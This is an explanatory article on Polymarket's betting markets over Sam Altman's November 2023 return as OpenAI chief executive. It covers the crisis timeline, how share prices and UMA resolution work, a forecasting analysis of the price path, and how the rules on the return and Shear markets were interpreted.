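# Polymarket's markets on Sam Altman's return to OpenAI, November 2023

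## The OpenAI crisis and how a Polymarket bet works

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Less than five days later OpenAI announced that he was coming back. In between, traders on Polymarket, an exchange where people bet on news events with cryptocurrency, bought and sold claims on whether he would return. The main market was called "Sam back as CEO of OpenAI?" and paid out on Yes if Altman resumed the role by 31 December 2023. This return market was small, with 225 accounts trading about $367,000 in total, but the price of Yes rose from 10 cents on the dollar to about 97 in roughly two days. Reporters were logging the crisis almost by the minute, so the price can be compared with what traders could have known at the time.

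### From dismissal to reinstatement

OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman because a nonprofit's board governed the whole company, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on it. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed him. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that the board had lost confidence in him. The directors gave the public no details. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

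Altman learned of his firing only shortly before the public did. According to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who resigned that evening, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, told Altman on a video call scheduled for noon in San Francisco (3 p.m. Eastern). Brockman's account appears in Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023). *OpenAI*, a compilation of facts from that weekend by the blogger thezvi, puts the firing at 3:28 p.m. Eastern. That must be the time of the announcement, not the call, since Tech Brew's *A timeline of OpenAI’s roller-coaster weekend* (2023) puts OpenAI's post at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern, and Fortune had published Robison's *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) by 3:40 p.m. Eastern.

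Investors and staff began pressing for a reversal within a day. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) cites a report in The Verge that the directors agreed in principle on Saturday to resign and restore Altman, then wavered and missed a 5 p.m. Pacific deadline. Altman's side set another deadline for 5 p.m. on Sunday. That afternoon Altman posted a photograph of himself at OpenAI's offices with a visitor's badge, which many people took as a sign that he was about to return. There was still hope of a deal at 5 p.m., according to people familiar with the talks cited in Semafor's *Former Twitch Chief Executive Emmett Shear to become interim CEO at OpenAI* (2023), but the talks broke down later that evening over who would sit on a new board.

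The next few hours matter most for reading the price history. According to thezvi's log, Bloomberg reported at 11:16 p.m. Eastern on Sunday that Murati was aiming to rehire Altman. Minutes later, The Information reported that Sutskever had told staff that Altman would not return and that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, would take over as interim chief executive. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) covers both reports and is stamped 11:55 p.m., but Fortune seems to have updated the story, so that time is only a rough guide. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. An archived copy of his post (Nadella, 2023) is stamped 7:53 a.m. UTC on 20 November, or 2:53 a.m. Eastern.

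In Seattle it was still 11:53 p.m. on the 19th, and Microsoft's own page, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023), gives that date. Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023) uses the same date and so lists the Microsoft job a day ahead of Shear's appointment. That order is wrong, because Nadella wrote in the same post that he looked forward to getting to know Shear. Shear's own confirmation probably did come after Microsoft's news. He ended his post, which Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reprinted in full, by saying it was 1 a.m., presumably Pacific time and so 4 a.m. Eastern. Semafor quoted the post in a story stamped 12:53 a.m. Eastern, which is too early unless the editors added the quotation later or the stamp shows the wrong time zone. Either way, traders could read about Shear roughly three hours before they could read about Microsoft.

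The saga continued after it "seemed to wrap" at about 3 a.m. with Altman apparently leaving for another company, as Shontell (2023) wrote later that morning in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*. At 8:15 a.m. Eastern, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He also signed a letter in which staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. The exact minute of the letter's release is unknown, but Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported more than 500 signatures in a story stamped 10:45 a.m. Eastern. Tech Brew put the share at 95% of roughly 770 employees by Monday evening, and the final count was 745.

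OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return at about 10 p.m. Pacific on Tuesday 21 November, which was already Wednesday in New York and London. Microsoft added Altman's and Nadella's reactions to its page at 10:15. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, was to chair a new board with the economist Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, a member of the old board. The company was still "collaborating to figure out the details". It did not formally reinstate Altman until 29 November, as Metz (2023) reported that evening in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*. Traders later argued about the week between the two announcements.

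Eastern time was five hours behind UTC that month. Where the only available time is a news story's timestamp, the table lists it as the latest time the event could have happened.

| Event | US Eastern time | UTC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces Altman's dismissal | Fri 17 Nov, 3:28 p.m. | 17 Nov, 20:28 |
| First deadline for the board passes | Sat 18 Nov, 8 p.m. | 19 Nov, 01:00 |
| Second deadline passes | Sun 19 Nov, 8 p.m. | 20 Nov, 01:00 |
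| Bloomberg reports Murati's plan to rehire Altman | Sun 19 Nov, 11:16 p.m. | 20 Nov, 04:16 |
| The Information reports Shear's appointment | Sun 19 Nov, by about 11:55 p.m. | 20 Nov, by about 04:55 |
| Nadella announces that Microsoft is hiring Altman | Mon 20 Nov, 2:53 a.m. | 20 Nov, 07:53 |
| Sutskever posts his regret | Mon 20 Nov, 8:15 a.m. | 20 Nov, 13:15 |
| Staff letter is public | Mon 20 Nov, by 10:45 a.m. | 20 Nov, by 15:45 |
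| OpenAI announces the agreement in principle | Wed 22 Nov, about 1 a.m. | 22 Nov, about 06:00 |
| OpenAI announces the formal reinstatement | Wed 29 Nov, by 8:15 p.m. | 30 Nov, by 01:15 |

### What a share is and what its price means

Traders in the return market could buy Yes or No shares. A Yes share pays $1 if the market resolves to Yes and nothing if it resolves to No, and a No share does the reverse. Resolution is the final decision on the outcome, after which winning shares pay. A Yes share and a No share are together worth exactly $1, because one of them has to win.

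Polymarket's software lets a trader deposit $1, in a digital token that tracks the dollar, and receive one Yes share and one No share, or return one of each and get the dollar back. If Yes costs 10 cents and No costs 85, anyone can buy both for 95 cents, return them for $1 and make 5 cents, whatever happens at OpenAI. If the two prices add up to more than $1, a trader can profit by depositing a dollar and selling both shares. These trades push the sum of the prices back towards $1, give or take trading costs.

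Traders set the price through an order book, a running list of their offers to buy and sell shares. If the highest offer to buy a Yes share is 9 cents and the lowest offer to sell one is 11 cents, the market price is quoted as about 10 cents. A trade happens when someone accepts a standing offer or posts a new one that meets it. The exchange can also match two buyers. If one bids 10 cents for Yes and another bids 90 cents for No, their combined $1 is enough to create a new pair of shares, and each buyer gets the one they wanted.

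In a small market, the depth of the order book, meaning the number of shares on offer at each price, matters a lot. Suppose 100 Yes shares are on offer at 10 cents, another 100 at 14 and another 100 at 20. A trader who wants 300 right away pays $44, or nearly 15 cents each, and leaves nothing on offer below 20 cents. That one purchase doubles the price without any news.

People usually read a share's price as a probability, so 10 cents means 10%. Kota (2026) justifies this reading in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* by noting that traders have an incentive to buy if they think the true probability is higher than the price, and to sell if they think it is lower. For example, 100 Yes shares at 10 cents cost $10 and pay either $100 or nothing, so the buyer makes $90 or loses $10. If Altman's chance of returning is 10%, the average payout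 is $10 and the bet breaks even on average. If the buyer thinks the chance is 25%, they expect an average payout of $25 and a profit of $15, and buying more looks worthwhile until the price reaches 25 cents. In general, a buyer who pays *p* for a share and believes the probability is *q* has an expected profit of *q* − *p*.

The person on the other side pays $90 for 100 No shares, and stands to gain $10 or lose the $90. Either trader can sell before the market resolves. A Yes buyer who paid 10 cents a share and saw the price reach 55 cents could sell the 100 shares for $55 and keep a $45 profit, even if Altman never returned to OpenAI.

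Kota cites research in which prediction markets were closer to the result than polls 74% of the time across five US presidential elections. That is some evidence for trusting this implied probability, but elections draw far more than 225 traders and have months of polling. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) lists several things that can hold a price away from its final value: unclear rules, money locked up until the payout, fees, and old offers that nobody has withdrawn. For example, a trader who is nearly certain of Yes may still decline to pay 98 cents if the last 2 cents could take weeks to arrive.

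The price of a Polymarket bet concerns how the market will resolve, which can differ from how most people would describe the event. Every market has published rules that state what has to happen, by when, and on what evidence. These rules determine the payout, even if the title suggests a different outcome. A buyer of "Sam back as CEO of OpenAI?" was therefore betting on how somebody would apply the rules.

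### How UMA decides an outcome

Software on a blockchain cannot access news reports by itself, so someone has to enter the outcome. Polymarket uses UMA, a separate blockchain protocol whose users submit answers and stake money on them.

The process starts when someone proposes an answer, such as Yes, and posts a bond, a deposit they lose if the answer turns out to be wrong. A challenge period follows, which Kota puts at two hours to two days. If nobody objects, the answer stands and the winning shares pay out. Anyone who objects must also post a bond for the objection to count as a formal dispute, so traders' complaints in a comment section don't qualify.

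Polymarket's software adds a step in which, as Nechepurenko describes it, the first dispute only resets the question and the process begins again with a new proposal. If someone disputes the new proposal too, the question can go to a vote of UMA token holders. They commit to their answers in secret and reveal them afterwards, so they can't simply copy each other. The vote takes 48 to 96 hours, according to Kota, and holders who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens.

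Besides Yes and No, the voters can choose to split the payout, which gives each share 50 cents. They can also find that the proposal came too early, and the question then waits for a new proposal. This last option matters when an event is announced before it happens, because a proposer can be right about the outcome but propose it too soon.

Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 for 159,447 proposals, about 1%, and Kota puts the rate at roughly 1.5%. Polymarket was much smaller in 2023 and most of this activity came later, so these rates are a poor guide to the odds of a dispute in any one market that year. A dispute can be entirely about a market's wording. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with over $200 million in volume on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore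 a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, traders disagreed about whether that was a suit, and the token holders settled on No. Wen, Zhou and Huang also warn that a small group of token holders could sway a vote if voting power is concentrated or few people take part.

In 2023, anyone willing to post the bond could propose an answer. UMA has since added a managed version in which a question can have a list of approved proposers, and recent descriptions of Polymarket often refer to that version. Both versions have a bond, a challenge period and a vote as a last resort.

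### Who could trade in 2023

Americans could not legally bet on Polymarket. In an order of 3 January 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, found that Polymarket's operator had been offering event contracts without the required registration. The regulator fined the company $1.4 million and told it to wind down the markets that broke the rules. Polymarket kept operating abroad and barred people in the United States from trading. Customers elsewhere were subject to the laws of their own countries.

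The order applied to Polymarket, which enforced the ban mainly by blocking US internet addresses. A determined person can get around such a block, and nobody knows how many did. But the ban formally excluded most of the people with first-hand knowledge of the talks, since OpenAI, its staff and its main investors were nearly all in the United States.

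## The price of Altman's return, from the dismissal to the agreement

Most of the return market's surviving price history comes from three stories in CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, which give prices from 20, 21 and 22 November. No prices from the first two days of the crisis seem to have survived.

### From 10 cents to 97

CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023) put Yes at 10 cents and tied the fall to the news that Shear had the job. Microsoft's hiring of Altman probably had nothing to do with the drop, because the story almost certainly came out nine minutes before Nadella announced the hire. The story's timestamp is 7:44 a.m. on 20 November, with no time zone, but CoinDesk used UTC for the update notes on a later story about Altman, and 7:44 a.m. UTC was 2:44 a.m. in New York. If the timestamp were in Eastern time, the story would have come out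 nearly five hours after Nadella's post, and it would be very odd for a reporter to leave Microsoft out altogether.

It is less clear how far the price fell that night. CoinDesk wrote that the outcome "flipped" on Sunday, which suggests that Yes had been above 50 cents, but it gave no earlier figure. A price above 50 cents would fit the events of Sunday afternoon, when Altman was back at OpenAI's office negotiating.

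The market's opening date is also missing. A tiny Polymarket market on whether Altman would tweet by Sunday night gives a rough clue. Under its rules, which appear on Struct, a site that displays blockchain trading data, tweets counted from 1 p.m. Eastern on Friday 17 November. OpenAI announced the dismissal more than two hours later, so Polymarket presumably backdated the start. The tweet market must have opened by Sunday, when it ended, so Polymarket was already listing Altman markets that weekend. The return market was trading by Sunday evening at the latest, but it is unknown whether anyone could bet on it on Saturday, when the directors came close to resigning.

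CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) reports that on Monday the price of Yes shares fell as low as 18 cents by midday, rose back to 50 cents, and then hovered between 48 and 53 cents during the afternoon. Late that evening in the US, Bloomberg reported intensive talks about reuniting the company, and the price "flipped again". It was 55 cents when CoinDesk published its article at 07:33 UTC on Tuesday.

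A low of 18 cents makes little sense for a day that began at 10, unless the price had already climbed above 18 in the morning and then dropped. CoinDesk's phrase "back up" suggests that it had been near 50. If so, Yes went from 10 cents to about 50, down to 18 and up to 50 again in roughly twelve hours. CoinDesk may instead have worded it loosely, and the price may have risen more or less steadily.

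The timing of the low matters for judging how traders took the staff letter. Windows Central (2023) had reported the letter, with more than 500 names, by 9:36 a.m. Eastern, over an hour before the Fortune report on it. If the low of 18 cents came close to noon, it came more than two hours after most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave. That would be a surprisingly weak response, although part of the letter could have hurt the price of Yes. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, which made it more believable that Altman would rebuild his team there. But "by mid-day" could also describe a low at 8 a.m., before the letter was out.

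Blockchain data could be used to reconstruct the return market's trading over the whole weekend, including the date it opened. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) provides an archive of 1.2 billion trades on Polymarket's first-generation exchange, starting in November 2022, with the time, price and direction of each trade. The return market's trades should be among them.

No price is recorded between the 55-cent quote and OpenAI's announcement of the agreement in principle at about 06:00 UTC on Wednesday. CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* describes individual traders' positions, which imply a price of about 97 cents, but does not give the price directly.

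| Time (UTC) | Price of Yes | Latest major news |
|---|---|---|
| 19 Nov | Unknown, probably above 50 cents | Talks on Altman's return |
| 20 Nov, by 07:44 | 10 cents | Shear's appointment |
| 20 Nov, by about 17:00 | Low of 18 cents | Microsoft hire; perhaps also the staff letter |
| 20 Nov, US afternoon | 50 cents, then 48–53 | Staff letter |
| 21 Nov, 07:33 | 55 cents | Report of new talks |
| 22 Nov, by 08:26 | About 97 cents | Agreement in principle |

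### The money, the winners and the losers

Traders had bet $210,579 in the return market by the time of the 55-cent quote, according to CoinDesk. A day later the total was over $275,000. The final $367,000 was spread over 1,710 transactions, according to Struct. That averages about $1,600 per account and $215 per transaction.

These totals overstate how much money was bet while the outcome was still uncertain. If CoinDesk and Struct count volume in the same way, about a quarter of it came after the agreement, when little was left to predict except how the market would resolve. In the last 25 trades that Struct lists, Yes never cost less than 97.2 cents. One account paid about $5,290 for 5,294 Yes shares at 99.9 cents each, a purchase that stood to make it roughly $5 but added more than three times as much to the volume as the average trader did.

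CoinDesk named three accounts with large positions on the morning of the agreement. One was Xinako, who described themselves on X as a China-based crypto investor. They held Yes shares worth $44,777, bought at an average of 65 cents, and were up $14,956. They had therefore paid $29,821 for about 45,900 shares, which implies a price then of about 97.6 cents. Since the 65-cent average is rounded, the price could have been anywhere from about 97 to 98 cents.

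A second trader, Berkeleyverse, had bought at an average of 46 cents and was up 114%, to $10,703. That implies a price of about 98 cents (0.46 × 2.14) and an original stake of almost exactly $5,000. The two accounts' figures agree, allowing for rounding.

The largest holder of No shares was a user using the name Ilya Sutskever. Their position had lost 94% of its value and was worth $616, so they must have paid a little over $10,000. With No at about 2.4 cents, they held some 25,700 shares and had paid around 40 cents for each. A small error in the 94% or the 2.4 cents changes this estimate a lot, and the price could have been anywhere from 25 to 53 cents. Still, that is far below the 90 cents or so that No cost after the Shear news. The user seems to have bet against Altman's return mostly when other traders thought it was about as likely as not.

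Xinako's average of 65 cents means that some Yes shares sold for at least that much, although CoinDesk's highest quote before the agreement was 55 cents. They may have reached that price on Sunday before the Shear news, on Tuesday, or in the minutes after OpenAI's announcement. Xinako alone had put in the equivalent of more than a tenth of all the money bet by then, so one person's buying could well have moved the price.

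All these gains and losses were still unrealized. Nobody had yet proposed an outcome to UMA, so the winning shares had not paid out.

### Were the traders forecasting badly?

Altman returned, so a price of 10 cents two days earlier looks like a mistake. A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, or squared error. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

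| Price of Yes | Calculation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | (1 − 0.10)² | 0.81 |
| 55 cents | (1 − 0.55)² | 0.2025 |
| 97 cents | (1 − 0.97)² | 0.0009 |

The 10-cent price scored much worse than a coin flip and the 55-cent price slightly better, but one result isn't enough to tell whether a forecast was bad or unlucky. Events with a true probability of 10% happen one time in ten. A forecaster who correctly says 10% scores 0.81 that time and 0.01 the other nine times, for an average of 0.09, which is very good.

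The path of the price is also evidence of whether traders overreacted to the news. If they kept changing their minds by large amounts without getting closer to the truth, they probably did. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test that doesn't require anyone to judge how important each piece of news was.

Movement here means the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty means *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability. Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the forecaster ends up certain, all the initial uncertainty disappears, so the expected total movement is *p*(1 − *p*) at the starting probability.

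If the forecast moves from *p* to *p*′, the movement is (*p*′ − *p*)² and the fall in uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′). The movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′). A rational forecaster can't expect their own forecast to rise or fall, because if they did, they would change it now. The average of *p* − *p*′ is therefore zero, and so is the average of the whole expression. Adding up the steps proves the result for any length of time.

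Augenblick and Rabin illustrate it with two coin tosses and the question of whether both will be heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Half the time, the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero and stays there, and the movement is 1/16. Otherwise, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average movement is therefore 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

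The return market's starting price of 10 cents gives an expected movement, measured as the sum of squared price changes, of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If Monday's price rose without an earlier spike, the known quotes are 10, 18, 50, 48, 53, 55 and 97 cents, then 100 at resolution. Their movement is about 0.29, three times the expected amount. If Yes also rose to 50 cents on Monday morning before falling to 18, the total is about 0.55, or six times the expected amount.

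A long shot that comes in usually produces a lot of movement, so this isn't necessarily overreaction. A rational 10% forecast that jumps straight to the answer will fall to zero nine times out of ten, with a movement of 0.01. One time in ten it will rise to 100%, with a movement of 0.81, which is nine times the average. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a single sequence starting at 10% would need a movement above 1.64 before one could reject rationality with 95% confidence. The return market's known quotes give a movement far below that. But the threshold is deliberately cautious, so staying under it doesn't show that the traders were rational.

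The choice of quotes also affects the total. CoinDesk reported one price because it was a low, and measuring a price at its turning points shows more movement than checking it at fixed times. Gaps in the record could raise or lower the total. The step from 55 to 97 cents contributes 0.18 as a single jump, but would contribute only half that if the price paused at 76 on the way. Any reversal that CoinDesk missed would raise the total.

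Starting at 10 cents is also a choice, and it skews the result because 10 cents is the lowest price anyone reported. If Yes was at 60 cents on Sunday evening, the expected movement is 0.24. The fall to 10 cents then adds 0.25 to the actual total, bringing it to between 0.54 and 0.80, or about two to three times the expected amount.

Thin trading adds movement too. If one large purchase raises the price of Yes from 10 cents to 20 and the price then falls back, the two changes add 0.02, more than a fifth of the movement expected from a 10-cent start. Augenblick and Rabin found that movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal in sports markets on Betfair, a large betting exchange, after they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Nobody has cleaned the return market's prices in this way, and they were probably noisier because the market had only 225 traders.

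Thin markets may be less accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the exchange Kalshi beat poll-based models in the 2024 presidential and Senate races but was less accurate in its low-volume markets on individual House districts. Good results from Polymarket's biggest markets are weak evidence that its thin ones are accurate. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) rated 68.2% of its sample as well calibrated, meaning roughly that prices matched outcomes, but the sample came from the 1,000 highest-volume markets, and according to the paper the figure should not be applied to the whole platform.

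A proper test would pool many markets, because Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take about five to ten markets as volatile as this one. When they applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than rational forecasters would show. Some overreaction is therefore normal, and Polymarket's traders probably overreacted too on a night when Bloomberg and The Information published opposite stories within the hour. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the same measure and finds that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Sunday's leaks would be a natural place to look for this pattern.

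### What a price with a deadline measures

The market's deadline was 31 December, so the 10-cent price on 20 November covered only a return within the next six weeks. A trader who thought Altman had a good chance of coming back in 2024 could still sell Yes. A high price also did not necessarily mean that traders expected him back soon.

In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) tried to separate these two questions by comparing Polymarket contracts on the same event with different deadlines. For example, one week before the United States struck Iran in February 2026, Yes cost 20 cents for a strike by 28 February and 75 cents for a strike by 31 December. Dividing the first price by the second gives an implied 27% chance that a strike would come by the end of February if it came at all that year. Across 282 such sets of contracts, only about an eighth of the information in the prices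 concerned when the event would happen, and the rest concerned whether it would.

They also checked how often traders predicted events that did happen, counting a price of at least 50 cents as a correct prediction. One day ahead, traders had correctly predicted 56% of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events and all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates were known in advance. The return market just about met this standard, with Yes at 55 cents about 22 hours before OpenAI announced the agreement.

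The 55-cent price is weak evidence of when traders expected the news. As a baseline, Fan and colleagues assume that an event is equally likely on each remaining day. With about 40 days left in the return market, this assumption gives only a 2% chance of the news coming in the next 24 hours. Traders following the talks surely thought a quick deal was more likely than that.

The Shear market was the closest thing to a second deadline. Traders there put the chance that Shear would keep the job through 26 November at 68%. If Altman could return only by replacing Shear, this implies at most a 32% chance of his return by that Sunday, and at least 23 of the return market's 55 percentage points were for a return in the five weeks after it. These figures are rough because the Shear market was even thinner than the return market, but they suggest that many traders who expected Altman back thought his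 return would take longer than it did.

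## What counted as a return: settling the two markets on the chief executive

OpenAI announced on 22 November that Altman would return, and formally reinstated him on 29 November. Anyone settling a bet on his return had to decide which date counted. The choice hardly mattered for the return market, because both dates fell before its 31 December deadline. But it could decide who got paid in the Shear market, Polymarket's bet on whether Emmett Shear would remain chief executive, because that market's deadline of 26 November fell between the two dates.

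### Announced or in office

The return market's outcome depended on whether Altman "resumes his role as CEO of OpenAI" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern on 31 December, according to its rules, which appear on Struct. The evidence was to come from official statements by OpenAI and Altman and from "a consensus of credible reporting". The rules did not cover a return that OpenAI had announced but not yet carried out.

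The case for paying out on 22 November rests mostly on press reports. Less than an hour after OpenAI's post, Fortune published Gordon (2023), *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, with a photo caption stating that OpenAI had "reinstated" him. A few hours later, Taylor (2023) wrote in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement* that Shear had "handed the OpenAI reins back to Altman". If the rules defer to credible reporters, and those reporters agree that Altman has the job again, the market should resolve to Yes.

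The official statements were worded more cautiously. OpenAI said it had an agreement in principle "for Sam Altman to return", and Altman wrote that he was "looking forward to returning", which suggests he had not yet done so. The reporters were relying on these same statements. Gordon quoted the agreement in principle, and Taylor also wrote that Altman "was to be reinstated". They agreed on what OpenAI had announced but were somewhat imprecise about the tense.

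Other bets on the crisis had clearer rules. An announcement was explicitly enough to settle Polymarket's own market on Altman's board seat (Struct's *Sam Altman back on OpenAI board by Nov 30?*) and Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?* (2023). A strict reader could infer that Polymarket deliberately left such a clause out of the return market, although it may just have written the rules in a hurry.

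If Altman had to be in office, the date of his return is still unclear. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, written ten days after the firing, described him as "back" at a company whose staff had returned to work, but called the old directors "soon-to-be-former". He had probably resumed the role by then if that means doing the work, but if it means holding the title, the best date is 29 November, when OpenAI published Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Altman's message to staff began "I am returning to OpenAI as CEO", and Metz reported that OpenAI had "officially reinstated" him.

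The strict reading fits the rules better, because someone who has agreed in principle to take a job back has not yet resumed it. But Yes wins on either reading, so the choice affects only the date of payment. It would have mattered more if the deal had collapsed that week. Traders who thought the announcement was enough would have said that Yes had already won, and everyone else would have said that Altman never came back.

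### What a buyer at 97 cents could earn

Nobody had proposed an outcome to UMA by the morning of the agreement. There was good reason to wait, since a proposer who answered too early could lose the bond. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the challenges in their Polymarket and UMA data were to proposals submitted before the specified resolution time.

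Trading therefore went on, and with Yes at 97 cents or more, a buyer risked the whole stake for a very small gain.

| Price of Yes | Profit on a $1,000 stake if Yes wins | Chance of No at which the buyer breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 97.2 cents | $28.81 | 2.8% |
| 98.4 cents | $16.26 | 1.6% |
| 99.9 cents | $1.00 | 0.1% |

For example, an account called aenews-915 paid about $4,560 for 4,634 Yes shares at 98.4 cents, standing to gain about $74. Struct's list of trades shows that three accounts took the other side by buying 4,594 No shares for about $71 in total, and a fourth sold 40 Yes shares. The share totals on the two sides match to two decimal places, so this was almost certainly one large order that the exchange filled mainly by creating new pairs of shares. If Altman's return had fallen through and the market had resolved to No, the No shares would have paid $4,594.

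A buyer on 22 November who had to wait until 31 December for the 2.9% profit would have earned about 30% a year. Few traders can have had a safe alternative that paid nearly as much, so the price of 97.2 cents probably reflected some real doubt about the deal or about how the market would resolve, as well as the nuisance of having money tied up. Struct gives the age of these trades only in years, so it is unclear whether the price rose to 99.9 cents after the formal reinstatement, after a proposal to UMA, or earlier.

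### The Shear market

Under the Shear market's rules, which are also on Struct, Yes won if Shear remained "in the official position of CEO of OpenAI" through 11:59 p.m. Eastern on Sunday 26 November, and No won if he had "stepped down, been replaced, or otherwise ceased holding the position" by then. The evidence could be official OpenAI announcements or a consensus of credible media reports.

Only 114 accounts traded in this market, making 754 transactions worth about $93,000 in total. According to CoinDesk, the price of Yes fell as low as 32 cents during US trading hours on Monday 20 November, before reaching 68 cents early on Tuesday.

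That last price and the return market's 55 cents together implied at least a 23% chance that Shear would last the week and Altman would still return by the end of the year. A trader who thought this combination was impossible had a good bet. A No share cost about 45 cents in the return market and 32 cents in the Shear market, so the pair cost about 77 cents, ignoring the gap between buying and selling prices.

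| | Altman returns by 31 December | Altman does not return by 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Shear leaves by 26 November | $1 | $2 |
| Shear lasts through 26 November | $0 | $1 |

The pair makes at least 23 cents in three of the four cases and loses all 77 cents in the fourth. But the result also depended on how someone applied the rules. If the announcement of 22 November ended Shear's tenure, the pair paid $1. If he officially kept the title until Altman's reinstatement on the 29th, the pair paid nothing, because Shear had lasted the week and Altman had come back after that.

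The Monday lows are harder to interpret. If Yes was at 32 cents in the Shear market when it was at 18 in the return market, the prices implied at least a 50% chance that Shear would be gone within the week and Altman would not be back that year. Some traders may have expected OpenAI to fall apart or to find yet another chief executive. More likely, the lows came at different times, or a few trades had distorted one of the prices.

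The strict case for Yes is that OpenAI's post of 22 November did not mention Shear leaving, and that the company did not formally reinstate Altman until three days after the deadline. The words "official position" also suggest that the title mattered more than who was running the company.

The case for No is stronger, though, because Shear only had to be replaced, and reporters could establish that he had been. Taylor wrote on 22 November that Altman had replaced Shear, and noted that Shear had changed his profile on X to "Interim ex-CEO of OpenAI". A later profile, *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, dates Shear's time in the job from 19 to 21 November. Altman's reinstatement on 29 November does not prove that Shear held the position until then, since a company can go a week without an official chief executive. A judge could therefore have counted Altman's return only from 29 November and still consistently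 settled the Shear market as No.

Traders mostly took that view. In the last 25 trades on Struct, No cost between 95 and 99.8 cents, and it was at 99.5 in the final one. An account called Kendall Roy bought 80 Yes shares at 5 cents each, perhaps hoping for a strict reading, but later sold 139 at 0.2 cents. On the morning of the agreement, CoinDesk put the total bet on Shear at $40,000. If it counted volume as Struct does, more than half of the trading came after the news that should have settled the matter. Some of those traders were surely cashing out, but others may have been betting on how the rules would be read.

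### When the markets paid out

No formal dispute over either market has come to light, nor have the dates when the outcomes were proposed to UMA and the markets resolved. The final prices leave little doubt that the return market resolved to Yes and the Shear market to No.

Even a resolution date would not show when a particular trader collected their winnings, since they could have done so months later. Nechepurenko distinguishes resolution, which selects the outcome, from settlement, which makes the payout enforceable against the money on deposit, and from redemption, when the holder collects the payout.

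The closest thing to evidence of an argument comes from July 2025, when traders disputed a market on Andy Byron, chief executive of the software company Astronomer. According to Polymarket Guide's *Arguments for "Yes"*, a trader called Aenews cited an earlier OpenAI market in which an interim chief executive had counted as the chief executive. Aenews was presumably the owner of the aenews-915 account, which had traded in both the return and Shear markets. According to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification*, another trader, Domer, complained that Polymarket had handled its clarification of the Byron rules differently from "the OpenAI CEO market".

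Neither trader is quoted as saying which OpenAI market they meant. The Shear market is a plausible candidate, because Shear was never more than an interim chief executive and the bet made sense only if an interim appointment counted. But the complaint is about how Polymarket clarified its rules, and Polymarket can clarify rules without a formal dispute.

### How similar arguments ended elsewhere

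Polymarket traders who remembered that summer's dispute over the word "found" had reason not to treat the meaning of "resumes his role" as obvious. In June 2023, traders bet on whether searchers would find the Titan, a submersible that had disappeared on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic. It had imploded, and searchers found only debris, so traders disagreed about whether that counted as finding the submarine. UMA's token holders voted to resolve the market to Yes. CoinDesk recalled the case in its story on Altman's return, along with complaints that a few large token holders controlled the vote.

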